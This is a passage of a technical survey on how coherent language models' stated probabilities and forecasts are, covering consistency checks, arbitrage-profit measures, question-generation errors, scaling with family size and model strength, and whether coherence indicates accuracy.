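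Most of the other correlations are too uncertain to interpret. Paleka and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and prompt and left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. With 14 independent data points, a correlation below about 0.53 would not differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and these points are not independent, because some come from the same model with a different prompt. The 0.92 is the only correlation above 0.9. Switching to the frequentist metric on the same site questions raises the correlation for expected evidence from 0.20 to 0.77.

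General ability may also explain part of the pattern, since stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The overall consistency score correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.62 and 0.49.

The failure rates in the last column are hard to compare across checks. An implication only rules out credences in the wrong order, so two random numbers would satisfy it about half the time but would almost never satisfy an equation such as the negation rule. The low failure rate on implications therefore doesn't show that o1-mini understood them better.

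### Questions that resolve in 2028

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions about events up to the start of 2028. One question asks whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union by then. The checks are meant to compare models on long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model does not learn the answers from them. A developer could still train a model to answer these questions consistently, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any future set secret.

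The one forecaster run on the set, GPT-4o with written reasoning, failed 66% of the conditional checks, 49% of the negation checks and 7% of the implication checks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a later run with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its average violation was 0.031, close to GPT-4o's 0.029, and fell to 0.026 after training that rewarded correct answers and good Brier scores. Violations of the "and" check fell by 75%, but violations of the negation check rose by 46%.

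No one seems to have published results on this set for a current frontier model. They would be harder to interpret, because the questions date from October 2024 and a newer model's training data may include evidence of how some of them turned out. One question, for example, is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row before 2028, and a single weak year would nearly settle it. The model's credences on such questions would be close to 0 or 1, which makes many consistency checks easy to pass.

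### Newer models and the evidence they see

Recent studies give different impressions of how much incoherence remains. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests models on prediction markets, reports that most models correctly handle mutually exclusive or nested markets, and describes this ability as largely mature. But recognizing that one market implies another is easier than keeping separately made forecasts consistent with each other.

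Yuan and colleagues tested separate forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a negation and a ladder for nearly all of them. For about a quarter, it also wrote a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. The credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1, and the root-mean-square error was 0.22. For the sets of outcomes, which should also sum to 1, the error was 0.47. On the ladders, the average reversal between neighbouring steps was only 0.019, but this average counts correctly ordered steps as zero, so the reversals that did occur were larger.

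These results are harder to interpret because GPT-5.1 searched the web separately for each question, and coherence applies to credences based on the same evidence. If one search finds a favourable poll and another an unfavourable one, a credence of 0.7 that a candidate will win and 0.5 that the candidate will lose may each be reasonable given the articles found. Giving the model the same documents with every question would rule out differences in evidence as an explanation for the inconsistency.

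*Latent Coherence* avoided the problem by putting all the evidence in the prompt. The seven models it tested almost always passed simple checks, such as whether probabilities sum to 1, but failed when they had to reason through a variable that the records did not state. Even then, the two sides of the equation differed by an average of only 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model. That is about 2 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

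### Ladders of evidence

*OptimismBench* includes another kind of ladder, with four steps that each strengthen the evidence for or against an outcome. For example, a ladder might describe a student who has completed one, two, three or four practice exams, and at each step the model would estimate the student's probability of passing. The benchmark counts a reversal when the probability moves the wrong way between steps.

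In English, the five models whose conjunction errors never exceeded 10% had reversals in 27.8% to 33.3% of cases. For the three models tested in ten languages, the reversal rate ranged from 26% to 47%. *OptimismBench* concludes that training corrects one-step incoherence more easily than inconsistent reasoning over several steps.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because only the rule for conjunctions follows from the probability axioms. The axioms don't require a student who has completed four practice exams to be more likely to pass than one who has completed three. The fourth exam might be a sign that the first three went badly. The questions describe different situations, so a bettor cannot combine bets on them into a Dutch book. Even if they were all about one student, coherence would only require the overall chance of passing to be a weighted average of the chances given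 each number of completed exams, and those chances could be in any order.

A reversal may still reflect poor judgment, but showing this takes some evidence that the expected order is right. The 96 questions form 24 ladders with 72 neighbouring pairs, so a rate of 33.3% is an average of one reversal per ladder. All five models, from three companies, had similar rates. The models may share a weakness, or the expected order may be debatable in some ladders. If different models reverse the same steps, a tester should ask people to rank those steps before counting the reversals as errors.

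The same scenario could also provide a strict ladder if the tester described one student and asked for the probability of scoring at least 60, at least 70, and so on. Scoring at least 70 implies scoring at least 60, so giving the higher threshold a greater probability is incoherent whatever the student's history. Fluri and colleagues mostly kept to strict relations for this reason, accepting that they would find fewer mistakes. They expected looser checks to become useful as mistakes get rarer, with people or trusted models reviewing each apparent failure.

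### Errors in generated questions

Even a check based on a strict relation depends on how the questions are worded. Fluri and colleagues reviewed their paraphrases by hand, but one of their published examples is faulty. In three of its wordings, the question is whether fighting between the United States and China will kill at least 100 people before 2050. The fourth refers to 100 casualties, a word that often includes the wounded. A careful forecaster could give the fourth a higher credence, which the check would count as an error.

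Dates cause similar trouble. Paleka and colleagues illustrate their question format with one titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its detailed rules accept a landing up to December 31, 2030. Suppose a tester adds a step to the ladder that asks about a landing before July 2030. This deadline falls between the one in the title and the one in the rules, so the correct order of the two credences depends on whether the model follows the title or the rules.

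The verification prompt for implications also rules out some other errors. It rejects the inference from "at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" to "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because the inference depends on an assumed world population. It accepts the inference from an epidemic defined as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people to one defined as more than 10, if the rest of the definition is unchanged.

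Yuan and colleagues measured how well such filtering works. A language model approved 1,562 of 1,587 ladders, 1,580 of 1,581 negations and 369 of 404 sets of exclusive outcomes. The researchers reviewed 50 approved examples of each kind by hand and found no mistakes. Because they checked only 50 ladders, the error rate among approved ladders could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

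An error rate of that size would matter far more for the implications in the 2028 set, where GPT-4o failed only 7%, than for a check that a model fails half the time. As models get more coherent, faulty questions will make up a growing share of the apparent failures, so testers will need to review more of them by hand. For threshold and date ladders, testers can avoid most wording errors by writing one question with its full rules and having a program change only the number or date wherever it appears.

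## How incoherence changes with family size and model strength

When a tester adds steps to a ladder or outcomes to a set, the incoherence score usually changes even if the model's individual answers are as good as before. One measure may rise while another falls. Anyone who claims that incoherence grows with family size n therefore has to name the measure and work out how it would change as n grows if the answers got no worse.

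### What constant errors look like at different sizes

Suppose a tester divides the possibilities into n cells, exactly one of which will come true, and asks a model for its credence in each. The credences should sum to 1. If each is 0.01 too high, the sum exceeds 1 by 0.01n, which is 0.04 for four cells and 0.64 for 64. But the arbitrage profit is 0.01 at every size, because lowering each credence by 0.01 makes the set coherent.

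Suppose the errors on the n cells are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Many of them cancel, so the sum of the credences is typically off by about σ√n. To exploit this, a bettor has to trade a ticket on every cell, so the profit per unit staked is about σ√n/n, or σ/√n. As the family grows, the error in the sum therefore increases while the profit per unit staked falls.

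A model could also overstate every credence by a tenth. The sum is then 1.10 at every size, and the profit is 0.10/n. For cells that are about equally likely, the three kinds of error give these results:

| Number of cells | Measure | Each credence 0.01 too high | Independent errors, σ = 0.01 | Each credence a tenth too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Error in the sum | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Profit | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
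| 16 | Error in the sum | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 16 | Profit | 0.010 | 0.0025 | 0.006 |
| 64 | Error in the sum | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 64 | Profit | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

A claim about how incoherence changes with family size should compare the model's score at size n with the score it would get if its answers were as inaccurate as at the smallest size. A tester can simulate the second score by taking coherent credences for size n, adding errors like those measured at the smallest size, and scoring the result the same way. The answers have got worse only if the real score is above the simulated one. To decide which kind of error to add, the tester can check whether the credences for each item sum to more or less than 1. A shared bias puts the sum on the same side of 1 for nearly every item, while independent errors put it on each side about equally often.

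The simulation also has to keep credences between 0 and 1, because this limit can turn noise into bias. With a hundred equally likely cells, each correct credence is 0.01. If the answers have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the model reports 0 whenever a credence would be negative, the hundred credences sum to about 1.40 on average. The model would appear to overstate every credence, although the underlying errors are only random noise.

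If a larger family adds relations instead of lengthening a single sum, a bettor's profit rises because the bettor can choose the relation with the largest error. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred averages about 2.5.

Li and colleagues' study of Jev and Qwen3.8-27B shows how much the choice of measure matters. Jev's average error in the sum rose from 0.064 for a claim and its negation to 0.141 for three exclusive labels. A constant bias in each credence would have raised it only to 0.096, and independent errors only to 0.078. Jev's three credences summed to more than 1 on 159 of 160 texts, which points to a bias that grew with the number of options. This pattern matches support theory, a psychological account of why people give more total probability to a set of possibilities when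 asked about each one separately.

With Qwen's token probabilities, the error in the sum was slightly worse for three claims than for two, rising from 0.293 to 0.319, but the profit improved, falling from 0.147 to about 0.11. The pairs and triples also differed in wording, since only the pairs contained the word "not".

### Stock forecasts over one to four days

Andrews and Sarkar studied a family of forecasts that grows from one day to four. They put 365,100 queries to 15 models about 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date) between August and December 2025. Each prompt included the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, but usually not the stock's name. In the basic version, they asked each question in a separate session and requested a single probability to four decimal places.

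The next day's scaled return can be below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or at least 1. These four ranges give 14 questions about one day, such as whether the return will be positive, or whether it will fall in one of the two extreme ranges. For longer periods, Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions about each day and added questions about combinations of days, for a total of 52 questions for two days, 122 for three and 248 for four.

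Most of the experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released ten days before the first possible date in the sample, so the outcomes could not be in its training text. On the one-day questions, the average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could explain almost none of the profit.

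The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Average profits ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, roughly a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Profits clearly differed in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, and Brier scores in 32. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score were broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

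GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of much newer ones such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for closer study because it looked unusually coherent in early tests on other data. Its lead suggests that coherence on this task doesn't simply follow general ability, but the models ran at their default reasoning settings, so the comparison also reflects how much each one reasoned. On a related test, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* found that the strongest models' stated probabilities came closest to accounting for their medical decisions.

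### More questions or tighter links?

Questions that linked two stocks raised the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar first asked the 14 one-day questions about each stock, then added 16 about combinations, such as whether both returns would be between 0 and 1. These increased the average profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic one-stock test. Linking several days also raised the profit. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the links, because both also added questions, and adding questions can never lower an arbitrage profit.

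To separate the two effects, Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions. In the two-stock version, every set had four questions about the range of stock A's return and four about combinations of a range for A with a range for stock B. In a linked set, the four combinations paired one range for A with each of the four ranges for B, so the credences in the combinations had to sum to the credence in that range for A. In a dispersed set, each combination used a different range for A, so the credence in each combination only had to be no higher than the credence in its range for A.

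The linked sets gave an average profit 0.00097 higher (95% confidence interval 0.00081 to 0.0012). A similar test with two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.0021 (interval 0.0019 to 0.0023). The number of questions was the same throughout, so it can't explain either difference.

Richer logical relations reveal more incoherence even if the individual answers are equally good, so these results don't show that the model answers linked questions less well. The model answered every question in a separate session, so its answer could not depend on which set the question belonged to. Each linked set imposes one more equation on the credences, which lets a bettor exploit errors that would not be exploitable in a dispersed set.

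The profit on the 14 questions about a single stock was higher when the prompt included past returns for both stocks than in the basic test. The questions and the relations between them were the same, so the added material must have made the answers themselves less coherent.

### Effects of the prompt

The comparison across days has a similar problem. Each prompt began with the number of days the forecasts would cover, and this changed the model's answers even to questions about the first day. Forecasts for that day were significantly more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days instead of two. Andrews and Sarkar therefore regard comparisons between question sets for the same period as cleaner than comparisons between periods. A tester could avoid this by mentioning the longest period in every prompt.

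Their forecasts for distant dates form another family, with exactly 14 questions at every size. The average profit was 0.0080 for a single trading day two years ahead, 0.0070 for five years and 0.0077 for ten, with overlapping confidence intervals. Incoherence did not grow with distance over this range. All three figures are well above the 0.0021 for the next day, but the long-range prompts also told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed. The difference may come from that wording instead of the delay.

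Irrelevant remarks had even larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, and most made the answers significantly less coherent. The worst raised the profit about tenfold. The two largest increases came from a note giving an uninformed gut feeling of 70% and one saying that the person felt optimistic. A remark about having had coffee that morning also raised the profit.

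Relevant information did not reliably help either. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but telling the model to count these frequencies itself and then adjust them raised the profit sharply. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline raised it much more. If a prompt gets longer or its instructions change as n grows, this could easily produce a trend unrelated to the logical relations being tested.

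Asking all 14 questions in one query reduced the profit almost to zero, about the amount rounding would cause. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently keep this many credences consistent when they are asked for together. Pairing each event with its opposite also helped, while pairing events with few logical connections made the answers less coherent. With separate queries, 95% of answers were identical on all five runs, which is why averaging repeated answers helped little.

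A joint query tests a weaker property than separate queries, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* also notes, because the model only has to be consistent within one conversation. Joint queries could also make incoherence depend on family size. Andrews and Sarkar did not ask all 248 four-day questions together. If the model could reconcile 14 answers but not 248, joint queries would reveal incoherence only in the larger family, while separate queries would reveal it in both.

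### Larger models that were simply more certain

Dragonevskiy compared the open model Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and also tested SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another family. The experiment used 600 small groups of related claims about real facts and invented objects. Each model answered yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English, and chose between numbered options in Russian. Dragonevskiy took each model's credences from the probabilities it assigned to the first token of its answer.

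Before the test, Dragonevskiy had decided to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model, since there would be too little incoherence to train away. All four medians were below this threshold. Dragonevskiy accepted the result for that measure and then examined the same data in other ways:

| Measure | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
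| Median profit, main test | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Median profit on negation, Russian yes-or-no | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Median profit on negation, English true-or-false | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Mean profit between these two formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Claims with a profit between formats above 0.25 | 25.0% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

The median in the first row hides large failures, because up to half of the groups can have profits of any size without changing it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the median profit on negations and rewordings was zero for questions about capital cities and people's ages. It was 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of claims.

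Profits between formats arise when a model gives the same claim different credences in different formats. The 7-billion-parameter model's average profit of 0.064 is what would result if its credence went from 1 to 0 between formats for about one claim in eight and stayed the same for the rest.

This average was higher than the 3-billion-parameter model's, so incoherence did not shrink steadily with model size. Dragonevskiy argues that greater scale cannot remove it, because a model trained to imitate people who disagree will give different answers when a question's style resembles one group's writing. But the two formats also used different languages, so some of the difference may come from weaker Russian.

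The readout was also unreliable. Dragonevskiy discarded the first run because one of the Cyrillic answer letters began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. Answers in the numbered format barely correlated with those in the other formats and could flip when the prompt began with an irrelevant remark, so the later analysis excluded that format.

A later check undermined the apparent improvement in the main test. Dragonevskiy measured how far each credence was from 0.5, on a scale where 0 means an even chance and 1 means complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question. Its tenth-percentile score ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across kinds of question, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a credence of about 0.95 or 0.05. The 3-billion-parameter model was similarly certain. The smallest model scored between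 0.3 and 0.7, which corresponds to more moderate credences, such as 0.81 to 0.95.

The two larger Qwen models thus passed many checks because of saturation. Dragonevskiy concludes that the apparent growth in coherence is at least partly growth in certainty, and that the two can't be told apart by profit alone.

SmolLM3, by contrast, was much more confident about real facts than about invented objects, as a model should be if it cannot know anything about the invented ones. Near-certainty is therefore not inevitable at 3 billion parameters. *Latent Coherence* reduces the problem by using only questions whose correct probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.9.

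### Comparisons within one model family

Two other studies compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, of different sizes within the same family. The studies reached opposite conclusions, although both included Llama 3 and versions of Qwen.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to evidence. In one example, a speaker mentions liking to read social observers and then names a favourite author. This preference should change the model's odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare by a factor that depends on how probable the model finds the preference in a reader of each. Imran and colleagues compared the required change with the actual change over 6,460 combinations of authors or other categories, evidence and preceding conversation.

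The measure is the correlation between the two changes, on a logarithmic scale. It rose from 0.66 for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for the one with 8 billion, and from 0.67 for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion to 0.74 for the one with 15 billion. Across all five model families, it correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.91).

A model can have a high correlation without being coherent. If it always moved half as far as it should on this scale, it would have a correlation of 1 and still violate Bayes' theorem every time. All the models moved too little on average. Suppose the evidence should raise a credence from 0.50 to 0.80. The fitted lines for the two Llama models imply that the smaller would raise it to about 0.63 and the larger to about 0.65. The larger model does better, but the rise in correlation from 0.66 to 0.74 makes the remaining error look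 much smaller than it is.

Imran and colleagues suggest that the choice of measure may explain why Fluri and colleagues found little improvement on Bayes' rule between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measures based on error size can penalize a model for more confident predictions. If a stronger model makes larger updates in the right direction but still falls short by the same proportion, its errors grow while its correlation stays the same.

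The opposite result comes from Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, who tested 12 base models from three families with sentences to complete. "A golden retriever is a dog" implies "a golden retriever is a mammal", so the second should be at least as probable. The share of such implications that models satisfied better than chance fell as they got larger:

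| Family | Smallest model | Implications satisfied | Largest model | Implications satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 79.7% | 12 billion | 45.2% |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 68.7% | 8 billion | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 82.8% | 14 billion | 64.1% |

Transitive inferences showed a similar decline, while results on negation stayed between 16% and 23% with no clear trend.

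The way credences are read from next-word probabilities may explain the decline better than incoherent beliefs do. "Dog" and "mammal" are both true of a golden retriever, but only one can be the next word after "a golden retriever is a". A model that has learned that people usually write "dog" will give "mammal" less probability, however high its credence that dogs are mammals. Richardson and colleagues rescale the probabilities to allow for several acceptable words, and their results hold for different versions of this adjustment. But the rescaled number still depends on how often people use a word, and Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

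*OptimismBench* provides a more direct comparison by asking models trained as assistants for stated probabilities. For each of 60 scenarios, it asks separately for the probability of success and of failure, which should sum to 100%. This table gives the average distance of the sum from 100, in percentage points. The last column combines that average with the variation between scenarios into a root-mean-square error, which does not let positive and negative errors cancel:

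| Developer | Model | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | 15.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | 12.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 | 13.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 | 10.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 | 8.2 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 | 8.8 |
| Google | Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 | 9.1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small | +9.6 | 15.2 |
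| Mistral | Mistral Large | +12.2 | 16.2 |

The larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more coherent than the smaller ones, while those from Google and Mistral were about the same or slightly worse. Even the best model's two answers typically missed a sum of 100 by about eight points. *OptimismBench* leaves out answers of exactly 50%, because some models give them instead of refusing to answer.

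Training after the base stage can matter as much as size. Among Qwen3 models trained for chat, the average error shrank from −21.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters to −0.1 at 14 billion. But the base versions went from −12.4 to +16.1, so the larger model's average error was close to zero only after the additional training. Llama models showed no steady improvement with size even after chat training, with average errors of +7.3 points at 1 billion parameters, +21.9 at 8 billion and +12.2 at 70 billion. The Llama comparisons by Matta and colleagues were too small to be conclusive.

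### More reasoning from the same model

Varying one model's reasoning budget avoids the differences in training that complicate comparisons between models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* compares models with and without reasoning on a family of problems indexed by the number of observations. In one task, a guessing game, the model should update its credences about a hidden animal after each answer to a yes-or-no question. In another, it classifies fictional proteins from a series of measurements, so its credences can be compared with the exact answer from Bayes' theorem.

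When models answered without reasoning, they generally violated Bayes' theorem, while modern reasoning models stayed consistent over more than ten observations. Staying consistent over many observations is harder than getting one update right, because errors can accumulate. If every observation adds an error of 0.1 to the log odds in the same direction, ten observations turn a correct credence of 0.50 into 0.73. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the credence typically shifts by only about 0.08. A tester can compare a model's drift with these two baselines to see whether its errors tend to go in the same direction.

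Switching reasoning on may help more than extending it, since the length of reasoning did not predict coherence in *Latent Coherence*. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) varied the effort setting in nine reasoning models, but measured accuracy rather than coherence. It found no overall trend in accuracy from low to high effort. The setting made a significant difference in four models, but not always in the same direction. GPT-5.2, for example, improved from low to medium effort but no further.

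A small token budget can also remove answers from the data. At low effort, one model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, failed to give a valid answer 88.8% of the time because it used all 2,000 of its allowed tokens before replying. At high effort, it always gave a valid answer. In an indexed family, larger problems are more likely to exhaust a fixed budget, and those the model finishes may be the easier ones. Incoherence could then appear to level off only because the hardest cases are missing. Reporting the share of missing answers at each size would reveal this problem.

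## Coherence as evidence of accuracy when answers are unknown

If a model's credences are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, and the arbitrage profit sets a minimum for the error. A tester can therefore prove that the credences contain an error without having an answer key. Coherent credences can still be wrong, so the tester needs experiments to learn how strongly coherence indicates accuracy.

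### What a violation proves

Let d be the arbitrage profit, which is also the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent set. The proof takes two lines:

1. The correct probabilities of the claims are coherent, because they all come from one distribution.
2. Every coherent set differs from the model's credences by at least d on some claim, so the correct probabilities do too.

The correct probabilities can be either the truth values (1 for each true claim and 0 for each false one) or the probabilities that the evidence supports. The proof is more useful in the second case, because a credence that differs by 0.1 from the probability the evidence supports has a real fault. A difference of at least 0.1 from the truth value is often expected. For example, a sensible credence in rain tomorrow is usually far from both 0 and 1.

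Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The arbitrage profit is 0.15, so at least one credence is off by 0.15 or more, but the proof doesn't show which one. Only the second credence is wrong if the right probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and only the first is wrong if they are 0.4 and 0.6.

Kato develops this argument into lower bounds on calibration error that can be computed without the correct answers. These bounds can be much smaller than the average distance from coherence, because calibration only compares credences with frequencies. In one of Kato's examples, the answers to a question and its negation are on average 3/16 away from coherence, but the largest provable lower bound on their calibration error, judging each question separately, is 1/16. In a study of four predictors on two data sets, seven of the eight combinations passed a pilot test, and all seven then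 gave positive bounds, from 0.029 to 0.194. Each bound is an average over a set of questions, and Kato proves that nobody can assign it to a particular question without assumptions about the others.

A tester must know the correct probabilities to measure how much of a model's error its incoherence reveals. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, generated 1,000 small problems about populations divided into four groups, whose correct probabilities a computer can calculate exactly. They asked for the probability of the same event in two formats, directly and as a choice between two options. In one problem, the correct probability was 0.694, and Jev answered 0.84 when asked directly and 0.97 when given the choice.

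The average error of two such answers is half the gap between them plus, if the right probability lies outside that gap, its distance from the nearer answer. Here half the gap is 0.065 and the right probability lies 0.146 below the lower answer, so the average error is 0.211. A tester who doesn't know the right probability can measure only the 0.065, which is 31% of the error. Across the four models and interfaces that Chen and Li compared, the measurable part was between 11% and 52% of the average error, and the rest was error that both answers shared.

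### Coherent credences that are wrong

A model that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question passes every negation check but fails others, such as the product rule. A model that instead spreads its probability evenly over all the combinations of true and false that the claims allow passes those too. For two unrelated claims, it would give 0.5 to each, 0.25 to both together and 0.75 to at least one. These credences are coherent but contain no information about which claims are true.

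A model can also be coherent while certain of something false, like a forecaster who is sure that every stock will rise by 150%. Asking more questions helps only if one of them elicits a belief that conflicts with the mistake. For example, a model certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that Sydney is on the coast, is incoherent if it also gives 0.9 to "the capital is inland".

Asking the same question again doesn't expose such mistakes either. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. A detector that looks for variation between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 at separating varying errors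 from right answers, where guessing scores 0.5. On repeated errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, as expected, because these errors show no variation to detect. Comparing answers with a second model can help, since when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B repeated the same one only 9.6% of the time.

Even a long calculation can look sound when its errors have a common cause. Suppose the evidence gives a 30% chance that a pump has a worn bearing, and the probability that the pump fails this month is 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. The correct probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If a model misreads the inspection log and puts the chance of a worn bearing at 60%, it will get 0.58 whether it answers directly or works through the two cases, so its answers will agree even though both are 0.24 too high.

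Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found the same weakness in methods that look for knowledge in a model's internal activations. One leading method looks for a feature that is consistent across a claim and its negation, as knowledge should be. They proved that arbitrary features meet this condition, and in their experiments these methods picked up whatever feature was most prominent.

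Coherence and accuracy may still go together in practice. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) estimated the accuracy of several classifiers without correct labels, using their agreements and the logical constraints they violated. The estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy on four data sets. A violated constraint proves that there is an error, but classifiers can agree and still be wrong. The method worked because these classifiers did not share too many mistakes. Whether this also holds for one language model's answers to related questions has to be tested.

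### Two routes to the same probability

Peter Potash tested this on seven frontier models in *Latent Coherence*, using the law of total probability. One problem concerns a textile plant that may close. The prompt contains reports from three sources and their track records, and explains that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. It does not state whether one of the sources, the *Gazette*, is careful. In separate conversations, the model gives its credence that

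- the plant will close (the right answer is 0.307)
- the *Gazette* is careful (0.258), or careless (0.742)
- the plant will close if the *Gazette* is careful (0.114), or if it is careless (0.374)

Combining the last four answers gives a second estimate of the first, 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The difference between the direct answer and this combined estimate measures incoherence, and the difference between either one and the right answer measures error.

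The problems came from four families:

| Family | Records in the prompt | Fact the model has to infer or average over |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Reports from one to three sources, with track records | Whether one source is careful |
| Diagnosis | An inspection log, with symptom rates for three faults | Which fault is present |
| Causes | A table of counts, such as batteries by charging speed and production line | The factor that distorts a simple comparison, here the production line |
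| Linked claims | A real multi-step claim with invented names, and reports on its parts | Whether a linking part is true, or whether a source is careful |

Every family except the third had a version that gave every number and another that used words such as "usually". Potash measured differences in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

The two estimates can differ because of instability or because the judgments conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the differences for one problem are +0.5, 0 and −0.5, they average to zero. If they are +0.4, +0.5 and +0.6, rewording the question again won't remove the conflict. Potash squared each problem's average difference and took the mean over all problems, then subtracted a third of the variance between wordings to correct for the noise left in an average of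 three. The square root of the result is the persistent incoherence.

| Model | Average difference | Persistent incoherence | Rewording noise | Average error of direct answer | Rank correlation of difference and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
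| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Persistent incoherence can exceed the average difference because squaring gives large differences more weight. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most problems and far off on a few.

Gemini and GLM had the same average difference, but more of Gemini's seemed to persist across wordings, so averaging several wordings should help GLM more. But the estimates come from only 57 problems, and the 95% intervals overlap (0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini, 0 to 0.25 for GLM). The interval excluded zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Most of the persistent incoherence varied from problem to problem, so a fixed correction would not remove it.

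When the source and diagnosis problems stated every number, no model's average difference was above 0.055. On the hardest problems, which described linked claims in words, the average difference reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Verbal evidence was not the main obstacle, since the same two models averaged only 0.08 and 0.11 on diagnosis problems described in words.

### How much of the correlation is mechanical

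For every model, problems with larger differences also had larger errors. The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the difference exceeded 0.5 as when the difference was at most 0.1. Part of this is unavoidable, as Potash points out, because the difference between two estimates cannot exceed the sum of their errors. If two estimates differ by 0.5, at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more.

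If the errors of the two estimates were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the size of the difference between them would have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the size of the direct answer's error. Haiku's correlation of 0.40 is barely above this baseline, and GPT's 0.62 is well above it. Errors that the two estimates share lower the correlation, while a mix of easy and hard problems raises it.

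The correlations pool 50 comparisons from problems stated in numbers with 80 from problems described in words. The direct answer's error, averaged over the models, was 0.09 on the first group and 0.69 on the second. If every comparison in the second group had a larger difference and a larger error than every comparison in the first, that alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.71. A tester can see whether a prompt contains numbers without measuring coherence, so the correlation within each group would be better evidence that the difference adds information.

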